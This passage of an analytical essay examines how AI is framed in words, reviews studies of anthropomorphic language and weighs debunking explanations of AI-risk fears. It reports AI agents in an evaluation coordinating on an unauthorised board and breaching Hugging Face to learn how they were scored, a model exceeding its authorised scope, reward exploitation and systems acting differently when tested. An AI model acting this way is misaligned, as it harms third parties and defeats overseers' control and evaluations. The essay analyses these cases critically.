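Psychologists also distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and consciousness. Everyday language blurs the two. The technical argument requires only agency, since a system can be goal-directed in AI Impacts' sense without feeling anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. People playing against a chess program do this when they assume that it wants their queen. The assumption helps them even though the program presumably feels nothing.

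Saying that an AI system "wants" something can be a testable claim. For example, a game-playing system might always walk to the right, where its makers have put a coin. If they move the coin to the left and the system follows it, "it wants the coin" is a useful summary. If the system keeps walking to the right, the phrase was misleading. A speaker who says "wants" without such a test is asking listeners to assume the system would pass it.

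Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" as a description between the two extremes. They define it as a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. The term describes many current systems better than "creature" or "program" does. But a premise of the technical argument is that training may leave a system with objectives nobody specified, and calling a system an agentic tool assumes that this hasn't happened.

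The choice of words also affects whom people blame. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates they found was over whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind". They found that professionals use such frames to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. For example, if a bank uses a system that discriminates against applicants, the sentence "the system discriminated against applicants" leaves out the bank.

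### A creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a conference talk he published in October 2025 (Clark, 2025). He recalled that as a child he feared the shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures, but when he turned on the light he saw a pile of clothes, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He said that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose.

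That description gives listeners only two options, but there are others. The weather is neither simple nor very predictable, and nobody concludes that it is a creature. Most of Clark's evidence shows that AI systems behave in ways their developers didn't intend and can't fully explain. This is a good reason to reject "simple and predictable machine", but it doesn't establish that AI systems are creatures.

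Clark's best example is a boat in a video game, which he and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about in 2016. They had trained a system to steer the boat for a high score and expected it to finish the race. Instead, the boat went round in circles, repeatedly hitting a target that gave points, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished. Clark says that the boat was "willing" to do this. The word does no harm here because nobody thinks that a boat in a video game is alive. The example also shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal without being anything like a creature, so it is better evidence for Clark's worry than for his choice of words.

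He also imagines a factory where a newly made hammer announces that it is a hammer, to convey how strange it is that AI systems increasingly seem to recognise that they are AI systems. A talking hammer would be astonishing because nothing in how hammers are made could explain it. It is much less surprising for a language model to say that it is one, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about language models. This apparent self-recognition may still matter for safety, since a system that can tell when people are testing it might behave differently when they aren't.

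Clark knew that his wording could be misunderstood, so in a preamble added after the talk he wrote that the self-awareness of AI systems is "not load-bearing" for his argument. He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether they are self-aware or only acting like a person. But his argument does rely on self-awareness at one point in the talk. He says that the system now helping to design its successor is "increasingly self-aware and therefore will surely eventually be prone to thinking" about how it might want to be designed. Without self-awareness, he would need another argument for that conclusion, such as the claim that most goals give a system a reason to protect them from change.

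Clark's talk is less gloomy than its central image of AI as a creature. He calls himself an optimist about people's ability to align AI, speaks of taming the creature and living with it, and recommends that companies publish more data and listen to the public. Critics still accused him of fear-mongering. If he had called AI systems complicated machines whose behaviour their makers can't reliably predict, critics would have had less to object to, but fewer people would have repeated the claim.

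### A computer process that finds patterns

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that tests ways of talking about social issues, gives almost the opposite advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (March 2026) recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". Speakers can then add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are, but they shouldn't make that point on its own. The aim is to get people talking about biased data, corporate power and harm to poor and minority communities. The institute found that many people see AI as an independent force opposed to humanity, which makes it hard for them to notice the people who build and use it.

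The institute reports that the definition and the statement that AI isn't conscious calmed some people's fears. Participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured, and began to talk about it as something people can control. The institute counts this as a success because the conversation moved away from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns".

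The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, published in May 2026, reports 8,255 participants, although the samples it lists add up to 8,253. Most of these participants did not contribute to the finding about takeover.

| Method | Date | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, two rounds | December 2022 and August 2024 | 100 | Talked about AI before and after reading a message |
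| Pilot survey | Before the main survey experiments | 250 | Rated nine statements before and after reading one of five definitions |
| Survey experiments, three waves | July 2022 to March 2023 | 7,867 | Read one message or none, then answered questions |
| Focus groups | August 2023 | 36 | Discussed messages in groups of six |

In the pilot survey, people's understanding of AI improved after they read a definition, and 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. No comparison group answered the questions twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions a second time. The test was also rather easy. People who had just read that AI is a computer process for identifying patterns rated the statements "AI is a computer process designed by humans" and "AI is designed to search for patterns in data". Their agreement shows that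 they had read the definition and were willing to repeat it, not that they understood AI better.

The survey experiments gave stronger evidence because they compared people who read a message with people who read nothing. Two messages about the people who choose data, write code and check results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent compared with the control group, though only one of these effects was statistically significant. A message comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases lowered the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 per cent. Saying that AI "echoes" those biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.8 per cent, or by 6.5 per cent when the message also mentioned people in power. These effects are modest, as expected given that people had to look at the paragraph for only 30 seconds.

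The supplement has no effect size for the bare definition, and the survey had no question about whether AI might take over. The institute's claim about takeover rests on the interviews and focus groups. Only the texts for the second round of interviews, with 50 people, included the statement that AI isn't conscious, and those texts went on to discuss corporations, bias or human workers. Including the focus groups, the evidence comes from at most 86 people, with no control group. The definition may well have calmed some of them. Others may have changed the subject because the researchers had given them a different one, or said what the researchers seemed to want to hear.

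### Correcting a mistake or assuming the answer

Some of the people in these studies probably feared a takeover because they mistakenly believed that computers would wake up and resent their makers. If they learned that current systems give little ground for this belief, they were right to worry less, at least until they heard a better reason to worry.

The FrameWorks Institute goes further, treating the fear of an "existential threat" as part of the same mistake as the belief that AI is an intelligent being, and crediting the definition with correcting both. But the participants drew a conclusion about AI's agency from a fact about experience, and Carlsmith's argument depends on abilities such as planning, which a system could have without feeling anything. Learning that a chess program isn't conscious doesn't improve a player's chance of winning, and a virus can kill its host without being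 aware of anything.

"Computer process" has a similar weakness. It accurately describes every AI system, including any that could cause a catastrophe, so it can't help anyone tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Calling a person a chemical process is also accurate, but it doesn't show whether that person is dangerous. Listeners feel reassured because the computer processes they know, such as spreadsheets and spam filters, are harmless, and they assume the next one will be too.

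The definition also fit AI better when the institute began testing it. The institute's survey experiments ended in March 2023, and its examples include spam filters, fraud alerts and film recommendations. Companies have since built agents that write code, run it and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The institute admits that its definition leaves out technical detail, which is reasonable for an introduction. But the definition also leaves out AI's ability to act, which is what the dispute over control is about.

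The advice is still useful for explaining why a hiring program rejects qualified applicants. The speaker has good reason to talk about the data and the people who chose it, since a story about a malevolent machine would excuse those people. The same definition is unfair in a discussion of takeover because it presents human control as part of what AI is, while Clark's "creature" is unfair in the other direction. A fairer short description might be that AI systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes largely from training, that some can plan and act, and that experts disagree about how reliably people will be able to control them.

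### Matched texts about AI

Clark and the FrameWorks Institute both assume that wording matters a good deal. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from New York University, tested this more directly. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and 815 remained after those who did badly on a reading test were removed. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest products and films. Some read a version with anthropomorphic language, and others read a version from which the researchers had removed it.

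The researchers replaced verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinking" about it. They also described the system as an instrument instead of an agent, so that companies "use" it to make predictions instead of the system making them itself. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers kept the facts as similar as they could, so the experiment comes close to testing a framing effect in the strict sense.

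Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers then compared the average change in the two groups, using a statistic called a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the observed data if the wording has an effect, divided by their probability if it has none:

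BF₁₀ = p(data | effect) / p(data | no effect)

A Bayes factor (BF₁₀) of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Its inverse, BF₀₁, measures the evidence for no effect. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence, while anything between one-third and 3 is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence for no effect from inconclusive data, because a failure to find an effect may mean either that there is none or that the study was too small to detect it.

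With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For loss of control, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 7.1. A reader who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88 per cent (7.1 ÷ 8.1). The wording also made no clear difference to whom people held responsible, which critics of anthropomorphic language often worry about.

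For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The factor in favour of no effect was 1.9, which would raise the same reader's confidence that there was no effect only from 50 to about 66 per cent. The result stayed inconclusive when the researchers assumed that any effect would typically be smaller or larger. Since the worry about takeover mostly concerns systems built on language models, the combined figure slightly overstates how decisive the evidence is.

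The experiment also didn't test the most important case, an argument that AI might escape human control. All the matched texts were neutral explanations of how a technology works. Words like "wants" and "decides" may affect readers little in an article on film recommendations but more in an argument about what a powerful system would do. To find out, researchers would need to compare two versions of such an argument, one with a system that "wants" power and one with a system whose training makes it choose actions that increase its power. The participants also read for less than an hour, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to such language could have effects that one session can't show.

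### What the risk text changed

Another 97 people in the New York University experiment read extracts from three published texts about severe risks from AI, to test whether reading anything could change people's views in a single session. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37 respectively.

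The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because the texts were about that danger. Agreement fell slightly, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Beforehand, they asked whether AI can influence opinions and whether humans may come to rely on it too much, which are easy claims to accept. Afterward, they asked whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, including those who had read about film recommendations.

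Both groups that read matched texts answered the same questions, so the change of questions doesn't spoil the comparison between them. It does matter for the risk text, whose readers Hou and colleagues compared only with their own earlier answers. The other groups' scores give a rough check. Agreement fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points among people who read about language models, and by about 0.7 points among those who read about recommendation systems. The readers of the risk text therefore ended up relatively more worried about control than everyone else. This suggests the text had some effect that the before-and-after test missed, but the paper reports no formal test of that comparison.

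The risk text contained new claims, alarming examples and plenty of anthropomorphic language, so we can't tell which of these caused its effects. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style. This conclusion is plausible given the contrast with the matched texts, and it fits an earlier study they cite, in which anthropomorphic descriptions didn't change people's trust in AI products overall.

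They also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot and counted the anthropomorphic phrases. Readers of the risk text used more of these afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard. People who read the matched texts showed no clear sign of having picked up the texts' wording.

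### Beasts, viruses and thieves

Earlier research on metaphors had suggested that a single word could have a larger effect than this. The crime experiment that Maas cites comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). People who read about crime in an imaginary city were more likely to favour enforcement if the text called crime a "beast" than if it called crime a "virus", even when only that word changed. Their *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported that people rarely thought the metaphor had influenced them, and that it affected even those who couldn't remember it.

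Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) added a version of the text without either metaphor and found no effect of the metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated their studies in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* and found the effect again, but also found that opinion about crime had changed since their first experiments. A metaphor can change fewer minds if most people already favour the policy it suggests. Such effects probably exist in some conditions, but they seem too fragile to support the idea that one well-chosen word can turn public opinion.

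The crime metaphors also suggest different remedies, since people hunt a beast and treat a virus, while the verbs in the New York University texts, as in "the model thinks" and "the model processes", don't obviously call for different policies. Participants in the crime experiments knew nothing about Addison except what they had just read, whereas most people in 2026 have used a chatbot and formed a view of it. A closer parallel to those experiments would be to describe AI as an invader to some people and as a faulty appliance to others, then ask what the government should do.

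People also have their own metaphors for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. To measure how human-like each answer made AI sound, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would replace "AI" more naturally than "it" would. "AI is a teacher" scores high on this measure because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher".

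Over the period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34 per cent and their warmth (how friendly and well-meaning they made AI seem) by 41 per cent. Meanwhile, millions of people were getting used to chatbots that talk politely in the first person. That experience may have done more to make AI seem human than journalists' choice of verbs, though the study can't separate the two effects.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption that describing AI as a mind makes people afraid of it, because human-like and warm metaphors were associated with more trust in AI and more willingness to use it. "Thief" was associated with less trust, although a thief is also human, so people seem to care what sort of mind they imagine. Clark's mysterious creature and a helpful assistant are both anthropomorphic, but describing AI as an assistant may leave people less cautious than describing it as a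 "computer process" would. However, the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed explained only about a fifth of the differences in trust, and people who already trusted AI may have chosen friendlier words for it.

### One breach in different words

Accounts of a July 2026 incident show what describing AI as a mind or as a machine adds and leaves out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An August headline in Fortune called this a "rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", and Agence France-Presse reported that nearly 700 AI agents had "coordinated" it. OpenAI called its own account an "incident technical report".

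METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

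"Rogue" suggests a servant who has turned against its master, and a reader of the headline could easily imagine agents that wanted freedom or revenge. METR's account describes something narrower, a large group of agents that went far outside their permitted limits to get information about a test. This is closer to Clark's boat than to Frankenstein's monster. But the scale and coordination in the headlines are also in METR's account, and they are its most worrying parts.

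One could also describe the incident in purely mechanical language, by saying that software operated by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to another company's systems during a test. That description is accurate and, unlike "rogue AI", makes clear which company was responsible. But it leaves out everything that distinguishes the breach from an ordinary software fault, including the fact that the software consisted of hundreds of agents exchanging messages that no person had asked them to send.

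METR used the language of minds in the title of its report, which refers to the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Its wording is easier to defend than the headline's because the report records what the agents did, and METR said only what their motive seemed to be. Readers who dislike the word "collaboration" can replace it with the number of messages and lose very little. "Rogue" can't be replaced this way because nothing in METR's findings shows that the agents had turned against anyone.

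The breach is evidence for part of the technical argument, because it shows that capable systems can act together outside the limits their developers set, toward a goal the developers didn't intend. It doesn't show that the systems sought lasting power or that people couldn't stop them, and it has no bearing on whether they were conscious. Someone who had accepted that AI is only a process for finding patterns would have had little reason to expect the breach, and readers who think of AI as a creature might infer far more from it than the investigators found.

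## Explaining the fear by the people who voice it

In October 2025, Jack Clark shared his talk about AI as a mysterious creature, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that Clark's company, Anthropic, was spreading fear to get the regulation it wanted. This claim about Anthropic's motives could be true whether or not Clark was right about AI systems. Other critics have explained the fear of AI as a religion, as a picture of capitalism, or as unease about descendants who differ from us. These explanations shift the question from the machines to the people who build them or worry about them.

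| Explanation | What the AI system becomes | What the people who warn become | What the explanation leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | A god or a devil | Believers who expect an apocalypse | Whether capable systems will have reasons to seek power |
| Capitalism | A company that grows at any cost | Business people who see their own habits in a machine | Whether training may give a system a goal that nobody intended |
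| Fear of descendants | A later generation with strange values | Elders who dislike change | Whether AI systems could take control from people who are still alive |
| Marketing | A product so powerful that it is dangerous | Sellers who want customers, or rules that hurt their rivals | Every premise |

### What a motive can show

The origin of a belief can remove a reason to trust the person who voices it. Philosophers call an argument that tries to do this a debunking argument. The origin doesn't show that the belief is false; for example, someone who sells smoke alarms can be right that a house is on fire.

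Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears an expert's warning. The listener thinks the expert would give this warning 80 per cent of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. That makes the odds four times as high, 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent (4 ÷ 23). The listener then learns that the expert's employer profits from such warnings, and decides that the expert would have given one 80 per cent of the time either way. The warning is then evidence neither for nor against a catastrophe, so the estimate should return to 5 per cent but go no lower. If the motive raises the chance of a false warning only from 20 to 50 per cent, the estimate should be about 8 per cent.

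Learning who profits from fear of AI should matter much less to listeners who have checked the premises themselves. If they worry because they have seen how training can produce unintended goals, that reason is as good as it was before. Few people are entirely in this position, since even specialists take other researchers' results on trust. The explanation may also cover only some of the people who voice the fear. An executive's shares are a reason to discount what the executive says, but not what a professor without shares says.

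### Religion 2.0

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out the religious explanation in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk at a web conference in Zagreb. He says a listener can judge a strange but persuasive claim on the inside view, by examining the argument, or on the outside view, by considering who is making it and in what setting. He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to the door and argue irrefutably that a UFO will arrive in two years. Because they also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, he says, a sensible person would conclude that they belong to a cult.

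Cegłowski has a good reason for distrusting arguments that he can't refute. He used to drive home at night through the Vermont forests listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander, who believed one crackpot history after another even though they contradicted each other. If false arguments convince a person as easily as true ones, being convinced isn't evidence that an argument is true. Similarly, an expert's warning isn't evidence of danger if the expert would have given it whether or not the danger was real.

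Cegłowski then matches beliefs about AI to the parts of a religion. In his comparison, a superintelligence is all-powerful and all-knowing, like God, and is either benevolent or, if the programmers made a mistake, the Devil. Its followers plan to build their god, so even committed atheists can join. They believe that the fate of the world is at stake, that there is no time to lose, and that the movement needs money. Cegłowski also counts four routes to immortality, from medical nanotechnology to a backup copy kept by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in.

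The closest parallels with religion concern what people hope for from AI. A person can accept Carlsmith's premises without believing in immortality or a simulated universe, and an AI system could take power from people without being all-powerful. Urgency and appeals for money are common in religions, but also in campaigns for flood defences. A better reason for caution is Cegłowski's observation that enthusiasts give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their opinions independently.

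Cegłowski's opening example shows a limit of the outside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for apocalyptic fantasy. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they were right because of the physics, whatever their motives or manners. Cegłowski explains that they could trust the result because the laws involved were fairly well understood. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, which is more a reason for uncertainty than for reassurance.

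He also offers about a dozen objections on the inside view, which should be judged separately. One is that a brilliant roommate did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft, which suggests that intelligence needn't bring ambition. This is a fair challenge to the idea that capable systems will seek power, although companies have little reason to sell a system that does nothing. Another is that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into its carrier, and that an AI on a server would similarly have to persuade people to do things. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens this objection, because OpenAI's agents got in without persuading anyone.

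One of Cegłowski's objections supports the technical argument. He says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of designing a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Someone who agrees with Cegłowski about the webcam should give that premise a higher probability.

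The religious comparison has lasted. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk nearly ten years later. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), whose subtitle includes the word "crusade", extends the criticism to Silicon Valley's wider hopes of salvation through technology. This broader criticism makes the religious parallel more convincing, but it also includes more beliefs that the argument about misaligned systems doesn't need.

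### A devil in Silicon Valley's image

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that technologists have mistaken their own business practices for a property of machines. His 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and, to maximise its output, destroys civilisation and covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang says that technology companies pursue their goals with the same single-minded focus.

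He compares the strawberry fields to market share and the AI's missing off switch to the lack of internet regulation. He had found it odd that an AI clever enough to solve any problem would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't ask this either. Their leaders are presumably capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

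Chiang thinks the fears of AI are "probably genuine" but reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He rejects the theory that big technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from the companies' conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to issue the loudest warnings, was complacent about AI.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance can't refute a prediction. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but this doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. He added that anyone who looks for such resemblances will find them. For example, superstar physicists such as Einstein drew resources away from the humanities, so one could say that physicists imagined black holes in their own image, even though black holes exist.

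Alexander also objects that the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time, before Silicon Valley became interested. A theory about the habits of technology billionaires can explain why they found the idea attractive, but not why a philosopher at Oxford had proposed it.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way into the subject. They were partly right, because Chiang's concern about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon doesn't depend on his claims about superintelligence. But he also suggests that the fears reflect technologists themselves rather than a real threat, and that conclusion needs an argument about AI.

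Ted Chiang begins to address the risk argument itself when he says that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. One reader answered that if a superintelligence might take any of a billion forms, nobody should assume that most of them would be safe. Chiang later challenged a premise more directly. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that the idea of programs designing ever better versions of themselves becomes less plausible as one examines its assumptions. That objection matters regardless of how moderate technologists are.

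People who worry about AI can use the same comparison. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, including corporations, so a corporation can have a badly specified goal, as a machine can. In a Financial Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Russell describes the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with human components and a fixed objective of maximising profit. In his view, it has outwitted the rest of humanity and "has won".

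On this view, corporations are evidence that a powerful system can contain plenty of information about what people value and still pursue something narrower. That supports the technical premise about goals more than the idea of a complete loss of control, since corporations still depend on people.

### Strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years do now, so people alive today could come into conflict with more powerful descendants who don't share their values.

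In this comparison, AI systems take the place of those descendants, and misalignment corresponds to the ordinary gap between generations. Hanson admits that the most dramatic AI scenario differs in some ways. Its "descendants" are made of metal and mathematics, the change comes much faster (implausibly fast, he thinks), and a single dominant AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he doubts that it matters much what the descendants are made of. He also warns that if people had clearly foreseen earlier changes, they would probably have voted against most of them, including ones that turned out well.

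The argument is a useful test of consistency, because someone who would accept a future run by humans with repugnant values, but not one run by machines with the same values, ought to be able to say why. Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* takes seriously Hanson's charge that people who fear AI treat it as an outsider to suspect and dominate.

Hanson's explanation of why people worry fits some of them poorly. One of his readers replied that they and many of their friends generally welcome new technology, but fear superhuman AI because humans have eliminated many less intelligent species. Another pointed out that Hanson's list of differences doesn't highlight the possibility that "all humans die". Extinction differs from ordinary generational change, in which people lose something when their grandchildren reject their values but have usually had the chance to grow old.

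Hanson addresses that possibility in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He attributes part of the fear to prejudice against metal minds, then argues about the premises as an economist. He expects many competing organisations to supply AI systems and to test them thoroughly, because most mistakes will hurt the suppliers and their customers. He also denies that human kindness is the main thing preventing violent revolutions. Working adults could in theory kill all retired people and take their property, but laws deter them, and anyone who started such a revolution might become a victim of the next one.

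This serious reply doesn't depend on Hanson's view of anyone's motives. It works best while no group of AI systems is strong enough to ignore the law. Hanson accepts that a coalition might attempt a violent takeover if it thought it had enough force, though he doesn't think AI makes this a new problem. The retired people in his example also have an advantage that humans might lack, since most workers have parents and expect to be old one day. He suggests extending liability law, and perhaps requiring insurance, to cover harm to outsiders, but nobody could collect on a policy after a permanent loss of control.

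### Fear as a sales pitch

One version of the marketing explanation is that a company advertises its product's power by saying the product could be dangerous. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two kinds of hype, since both encourage people to believe the technology is enormously powerful. Investors may well hear a warning about superintelligence as a promise of large profits.

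Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens the public and legislators, and the legislators pass strict rules. Small companies can't afford to comply with them as large ones can, so Anthropic ends up with fewer competitors.

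The idea is plausible, because compliance often costs small firms more in proportion to their size. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues more modestly that a chief executive with so much money at stake deserves some scepticism when he asks for aggressive regulation. Listeners should treat any interested party's testimony this way, and they can do so without judging whether the executive is sincere.

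Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei (2025) points out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He adds that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

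The exemption is the best of these points because anyone can check it and it contradicts part of Sacks's account, since a startup that doesn't have to comply can't go bankrupt from the cost of complying. The law could still burden a rival that has just passed the threshold, and supporting it may have improved Anthropic's reputation. But Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that no other major AI laboratory backed the law. If it had protected large laboratories from competition, more of them would presumably have supported it.

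Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes Sacks's prediction that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. (The DMV is the office where Americans get driving licences.) Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Sacks also wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". That is a reason to oppose control by a few companies, but in giving it Sacks accepts that the technology is very powerful, which is the part of Anthropic's message that supposedly serves as advertising.

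Critics of the warnings have interests too. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when startups do well. Musk, who sided with Sacks in one exchange, runs the rival laboratory xAI. Nolan notes that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, is a partner in a firm that has invested in it. A listener who discounts Amodei because of his shares should discount all three for the same reason, but would then learn very little about AI from any of them.

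Many people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and in February 2026 he accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. Professors also have interests, such as selling books and protecting their reputations, but calling the industry's conduct Russian roulette probably wouldn't help the industry's sales.

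### What a pause costs

A company that keeps selling a product it calls dangerous gives listeners little reason to believe the warning. The warning is more convincing when the company gives something up. According to Kahn, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

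These decisions are evidence that OpenAI's safety warnings are not just advertising, since delays set a company back and can lose it sales. The shelved release is the stronger evidence, because a two-week pause sacrifices fairly little. But a cynical company might have done the same. OpenAI had just had to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's conduct suggests that it took a particular fault seriously, not that it expects human extinction.

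OpenAI's pauses are also poor evidence about Sacks's accusation, which concerned Anthropic and the laws it supported. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, and that the company was preparing to go public. This growth shows that Anthropic's warnings hadn't ruined its business, which fits the marketing explanation, but it also fits strong demand for the company's coding tools.

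Gavin Baker, an investor who discussed Anthropic on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings are poor advertising. Sacks could reply that they hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but he would need evidence.

Even a pause that cost billions would show only that a company believed its own warning, not that the warning was correct. The breach that preceded OpenAI's pause is better evidence about AI systems than the pause, and people who trust none of the companies can still read METR's findings about the breach.

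## Experiments on whether hearing the argument changes minds

Several researchers have tried to measure whether hearing the argument for AI risk changes people's minds. Most asked people how likely an AI catastrophe was, showed them an article, a video or a talk, and asked again. People usually gave somewhat higher answers the second time. Few of these studies included a similar group who hadn't heard the argument, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the argument itself.

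### Why a second answer can mislead

People can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the argument. They may have had longer to think, or forgotten the number they gave before. They may also guess that a researcher who shows them a frightening video hopes for a higher number, and so give one. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

A control group consists of people who answer the same questions but read something unrelated, or nothing. They also have time to think and to forget their first answer, so researchers can subtract their change from the change among people who heard the argument:

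effect of the argument = change among those who heard it − change in the control group

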